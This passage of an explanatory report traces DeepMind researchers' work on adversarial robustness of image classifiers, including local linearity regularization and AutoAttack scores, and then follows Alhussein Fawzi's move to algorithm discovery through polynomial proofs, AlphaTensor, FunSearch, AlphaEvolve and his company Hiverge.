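For example, suppose that the loss on an image is 0.2, the gradient predicts a rise of at most 0.3, and γ is 0.1. No permitted perturbation can then raise the loss above 0.6. A loss below about 0.69 means that the network gives the correct label a probability above one half, so the predicted label can't change. Qin and colleagues estimate γ with a gradient search that may miss the worst case, so in practice this doesn't prove robustness.

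During training, they search for the perturbation δ* that makes the straight-line prediction least accurate. They then minimise ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|, where λ and μ weight the two penalties. The search resembles adversarial training but needs fewer steps. With two steps on CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced a network with 0% accuracy under their strongest attack, while penalising γ gave 44.5%.

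The saving was greatest on ImageNet. With a cap of 4 on the 255-point scale, the new method used two steps where adversarial training used 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 processor cores. Adversarial accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and accuracy on unaltered images was also higher. Qin and colleagues tested only the first 1,000 images, so each score has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. At a cap of 16, adversarial accuracy was 6.1%, about the same as for adversarial training, and accuracy on unaltered images was 13 points lower.

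On CIFAR-10 at a cap of 8, adversarial training scored 55.26% and the new method 54.95% under an attack that looked for any wrong label. A stronger attack that tried each wrong label separately reduced these scores to 49.79% and 52.81%, so the penalty's advantage appeared only under the stronger attack.

Qin and colleagues also retested a published CURE network and found an adversarial accuracy of only 37.57%. This network may not be the one that scored 41.4%, because its accuracy on unaltered images was also lower, at 80.76% instead of 83.1%. When they retrained CURE with a smoother activation function, its adversarial accuracy reached 45.51%, still below that of adversarial training on the same architecture.

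The new method's link to the CURE paper is explicit, but how much of the method came from Fawzi is unknown because the new paper doesn't list each author's contributions. Part of its mathematics, an argument that penalising γ alone can be enough, draws on Martens's earlier work on optimisation.

### Training with unlabelled images

Fawzi's other training paper with the group has a weaker link to the geometry. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato and colleagues split the adversarial loss into a classification loss, for wrong answers on unaltered images, and a smoothness loss, for answers that change under perturbation. The smoothness loss needs no labels because it compares the network's answer with its earlier answer. They therefore added 200,000 unlabelled web images to the CIFAR-10 training set and raised the best adversarial accuracy from 52.58% to 56.30%.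 However, the new network had 106 layers and the previous best had 34. A 34-layer network trained with the extra images reached 53.35%, so most of the gain appeared only with greater depth. Like the curvature work, the paper is about smoothness around images, but it cites none of Fawzi's geometric papers.

### Later tests and current scores

The best independent check on these methods came from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They combined four attacks into one test, AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each defence. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's classification, and one uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model labels it correctly under all four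 attacks.

The table shows CIFAR-10 scores at a cap of 8. The networks differ in size, so the rows don't give a fair ranking of the training methods.

| Training method | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| CURE | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| Local linearity regularizer | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 56.30% | 56.03% |

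AutoAttack lowered the reported score for 48 of the 49 non-random defences that Croce and Hein tested, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. The exception was the local linearity regularizer, which Qin and colleagues had already tested with an attack so thorough that AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result. CURE's score fell by 2.9 points, which suggests that its original test was somewhat weak but that its robustness was mostly real.

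Other researchers later used the same linearity error to make adversarial training faster. One-step adversarial training can collapse suddenly, with accuracy under PGD falling to zero. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, found that the linearity error jumps when this collapse happens, and they penalised the error to prevent it. Their method, which also stops the training loss from falling too low, reached 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Seven-step adversarial training reached 43.4% on the same architecture and took more than three times as long for each pass through the data.

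The scores from 2018 and 2019 are now well below the best available. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's top scores in July 2026 were 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at a cap of 8 and 62.12% on ImageNet at a cap of 4. On unaltered images, these two networks score 93.6% and 78.8%, still below the 99.5% and 91.0% that the best ordinary networks reach. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the top scores may understate what researchers can now achieve.

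## From robustness to discovering algorithms

Fawzi moved from robustness to using AI to discover algorithms, and Kohli took charge of DeepMind's science programme, but several members of the robustness group kept working on robustness, verification or security for years.

Fawzi moved gradually from robustness to discovering algorithms. In *Algorithm Discovery with The Hive*, a Mindstone talk from about autumn 2025, Fawzi dated the idea of generating new algorithms with AI to around May 2018, ten months before the group's blog post. Fawzi was recalling this seven years later, but a 2019 paper is consistent with it.

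### Proofs of polynomial inequalities

In *Learning dynamic polynomial proofs* (2019), the three Fawzis who had proved the limit on classifiers worked with Mateusz Malinowski of DeepMind to train an AI agent to prove mathematical statements. Two of Alhussein Fawzi's robustness papers with Kohli's group came out the same year.

A polynomial inequality is a statement such as 1 − x1 − x2 − x3 ≥ 0, and a proof shows that it holds for all permitted values of the variables. The test problem concerned graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A stable set is a group of points with no line between any two. Let xi be 1 if point i is in the group and 0 if it isn't. If a line joins points i and j, they can't both be in the group, so the product xixj is always 0. Proving that no stable set has more than γ points means proving that γ minus the sum of the variables is never negative.

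Two rules produce new inequalities from old ones. Multiplying an expression that is never negative by xi or by 1 − xi gives another such expression, and so does adding several together with non-negative weights. For three points that are all joined to each other, a proof runs as follows:

1. Start from 1 − x1 ≥ 0.
2. Multiply by 1 − x2 to get 1 − x1 − x2 + x1x2 ≥ 0. The last term is 0, which leaves 1 − x1 − x2 ≥ 0.
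3. Multiply by 1 − x3 and drop the zero terms to get 1 − x1 − x2 − x3 ≥ 0. A stable set therefore has at most one point.

The usual, static method lists every product up to a chosen number of factors, then solves a linear program (an optimisation problem with only linear constraints) to find weights that make the products add up to the target. For n points that are all joined, this method needs products of n factors and a linear program that grows exponentially with n. The step-by-step proof never multiplies more than two variables together.

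Fawzi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose the steps, which is the difficult part. The agent keeps a list of inequalities it has proved, and a neural network estimates how much each possible multiplication would help. After each choice, a small linear program computes the best limit that these inequalities imply on the size of the stable set. The agent's reward is the improvement in that limit, so it can learn without human proofs.

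They trained the agent on random graphs of 25 points and tested it on larger ones. For graphs of 50 points, it proved an average limit of 8.89 with a linear program of size 200. The largest static program they tried had more than two million variables and proved a weaker limit of 10.0. Choosing steps at random gave 31.6. Every limit came with an exact proof, so a poor choice by the neural network could weaken the result but couldn't make it false. The comparison leaves out the computation used in training and stronger static methods based on semidefinite programming.

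This was close to the group's work on verification, which also sought upper bounds that hold for every permitted input. Fawzi and colleagues mentioned verification as a possible application but cited none of the group's papers.

### AlphaTensor

The next major result concerned matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computation in neural networks. The textbook method uses eight multiplications of numbers to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven. Large matrices can be split into blocks and multiplied by applying the same method repeatedly, so the saving grows with the size of the matrices.

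*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game. The starting position is a tensor, here a three-dimensional grid of zeros and ones. It records which products of entries from the two matrices contribute to each entry of the answer. For example, if the answer's first entry is a1b1 + a2b3, the grid has a 1 at each of the two positions for those products.

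In each move, the player chooses three lists of coefficients, u, v and w, which describe one multiplication. The lists u and v give the weights for adding up entries of the first and second matrix, and w gives the places in the answer where the product goes. The game then subtracts this multiplication's contribution from the tensor. When only zeros remain, the moves form a correct algorithm, with one multiplication per move. The player loses a point for each move, so the shortest solution scores highest.

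The player usually has more than a trillion possible moves at each turn. The team's agent, AlphaTensor, was a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Its neural network suggested moves, and a tree search explored where they led. Because it is hard to break a tensor into a few pieces but easy to build one from known pieces, the team also trained the network on five million random tensors with known solutions.

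AlphaTensor's best-known result is for 4 by 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Strassen's method, applied twice, needs 49 multiplications, and AlphaTensor found a way to use 47. For ordinary numbers it only matched Strassen's 49 at this size, but it reduced the count from 80 to 76 for multiplying a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 one. When the team added measured running time to the score, AlphaTensor found algorithms that suited one chip but worked less well on another.

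Fawzi was the first author and Kohli the last. Innovators Under 35 credits Fawzi with the main insight, which was to treat the search for algorithms as a game.

### FunSearch

AlphaTensor took reinforcement learning specialists several years of work. Fawzi said in the Mindstone talk that repeating this for every new problem was unrealistic, so the team turned to large language models. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) called their method FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

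FunSearch starts with a simple program and a function that scores its results. It gives a language model two of the better programs found so far, and the model writes a new one. FunSearch then runs the new program, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score. The team kept several separate populations of programs and regularly replaced the weaker half of these populations with copies of good programs from the others. Their results took about a million samples from a language model that they hadn't trained for these problems.

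The main test was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest possible set of points with no three on a line. Each point has n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and lines can wrap around the edges of the grid. In four dimensions, the points correspond to the 81 cards in the game SET, and the largest collection without a "set" has 20 cards.

The language model wrote only the function that set the order of the points. A fixed procedure added them one at a time and skipped any that would complete a line, so the output was always a valid cap set, however bad the function. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Only four of 140 runs found one of that size.

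FunSearch also improved a bound on how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions, n. The set's size is roughly Cⁿ, and mathematicians already knew that the constant C was between 2.2180 and 2.756. The researchers read the code of one program and noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically. They then searched only for symmetrical solutions, which let them handle larger cases and raise the lower bound to 2.2202.

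### Newer records

According to *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025), DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, extends FunSearch to other programming languages and can develop whole code bases. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known matrix multiplication algorithms for 38 of 54 sizes and improved on them for 14. Its algorithm for 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers uses 48 multiplications.

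*Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a fast version with 48 multiplications for any number system in which 2 has an inverse. That excludes arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 equals 0, so it doesn't replace AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication algorithm.

A separate question is how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply n by n matrices grows as n becomes very large. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best proven exponent for this growth from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60% of the improvement came from an optimiser the researchers designed, and the rest from AlphaEvolve's changes to it.

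*A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) proved that C is greater than 2.2292. This improves on FunSearch's bound by about four times as much as FunSearch improved on the previous one. The 512-point cap set is still the largest known in eight dimensions. *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* (Holden, 2026) combined two equivalent copies of it with 80 other points to build a record set of 1,104 points in nine dimensions.

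### Hiverge

Fawzi also worked on the early stages of AlphaEvolve, then left to start the company Hiverge with Hamza Fawzi and Bernardino Romera-Paredes, the first author of the FunSearch paper. Kahn (2025), in *Former Google DeepMind researchers secure $5 million seed round for new company*, reported its public launch on 16 September 2025. The FunSearch paper lists Fawzi at Google DeepMind in December 2023, so he probably left between then and the launch.

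Hiverge, based in Cambridge, England, launched with six employees. It sells a system called the Hive, which writes and tests algorithms for a customer's particular problem, such as planning deliveries. Fawzi told Kahn the aim was to give the best algorithms to companies that can't afford specialists to design them. The Hive won a competition run by Airbus on loading and storing aircraft parts. In the talk, Fawzi said the Hive started with a planner that did nothing and produced one that was 1,600 lines long.

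Hiverge has also published code that uses one processor to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 1.98 seconds. Fawzi's robustness papers used the same photo dataset, but this project is about training speed.

### Kohli's science unit

By June 2019 Kohli was running the science programme alongside the robustness team. He told Wiblin and Harris that the programme looked for problems too hard for a doctoral student with standard tools, where a dedicated team could make a difference. Its leading example was predicting protein structures.

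In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) traces the programme to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who believed that AI was ready for the hardest scientific problems and encouraged him to "establish and lead" the work. Kohli also mentions "a lingering desire to understand the deeper nature of our world". His account doesn't present the science programme as an outgrowth of the robustness work.

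Kohli was still publishing on robustness in 2021. ML Anthology's *Gowal, Sven* lists a paper from that year on adversarial robustness by Gowal, Huang, Kohli and others. The science unit's remit also includes software and cybersecurity, according to Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli*, which credits Kohli's team with AlphaEvolve and SynthID, a system for watermarking AI-generated content.

Fawzi says in the Mindstone talk that he was "part of the science team" at DeepMind, but doesn't give a starting date. His clearest organisational link to Kohli is therefore through the science team, not through membership of the robustness group.

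### The rest of the group

Kohli was the only one of the group's seven original members to co-write the AlphaTensor or FunSearch paper. Two of the group's occasional collaborators were also co-authors, Grzegorz Swirszcz on AlphaTensor and M. Pawan Kumar on FunSearch. Both had written papers on verification with several of the group's members.

The later work of four members shows where the group's interests went:

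- **Jonathan Uesato** was still working on verification in 2021, when he co-wrote a paper on proving properties of networks that express uncertainty.
- **Sven Gowal** published on robustness almost every year until 2023, then co-wrote a 2025 paper on watermarks that anyone can detect but that are hard to remove.
- **Krishnamurthy Dvijotham** founded an AI security research team at ServiceNow, a software company, and now leads work on secure AI agents at Google DeepMind, according to MATS.
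- **Robert Stanforth** worked on the 2021 verification paper too, then joined Dvijotham and others on a 2023 medical system that decides when to leave a diagnosis to a doctor.

The medical system addresses a reliability problem. On data from a British breast-screening programme, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers.

### Search and checking

Fawzi's two subjects are plausibly linked. The robustness group searched for inputs that make a network fail and tried to prove that none exist. AlphaTensor and FunSearch search for algorithms or mathematical objects and check them exactly. In both cases, the search doesn't have to be reliable, because the check catches its mistakes.

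This connection is an inference, because neither Fawzi nor Kohli draws it in the papers, talk, interview or essay discussed here. They come closest in the FunSearch paper, where they and ten co-authors prefer programs to neural networks partly because verifying a network's design specifications is "notoriously hard". In 2026 slides titled *FunSearch*, Omar Fawzi describes the method as a language model combined with trusted, fast verification, and applies it to proofs of polynomial inequalities, the subject of the 2019 paper.

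The comparison is limited because checking is the hardest part for a large neural network, whereas Fawzi's later projects focused on problems with easy checks. The check also isn't always a proof. FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into bins, which the evaluator scored on sample problems. On one set of simulated data, the rules used 0.03% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for a standard rule, but this doesn't guarantee good results on other data. The Hive scores its planners on a customer's example scenarios, so they have the same limitation.

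Fawzi commented most directly on safety in the Mindstone talk. Comparing ways to solve planning problems, he called neural networks a "black box" and "not safe to deploy", and argued for code that engineers can read. He was talking about dependable software, and he doesn't discuss wider risks from AI in the talk, the interview with Kahn or the published profiles.
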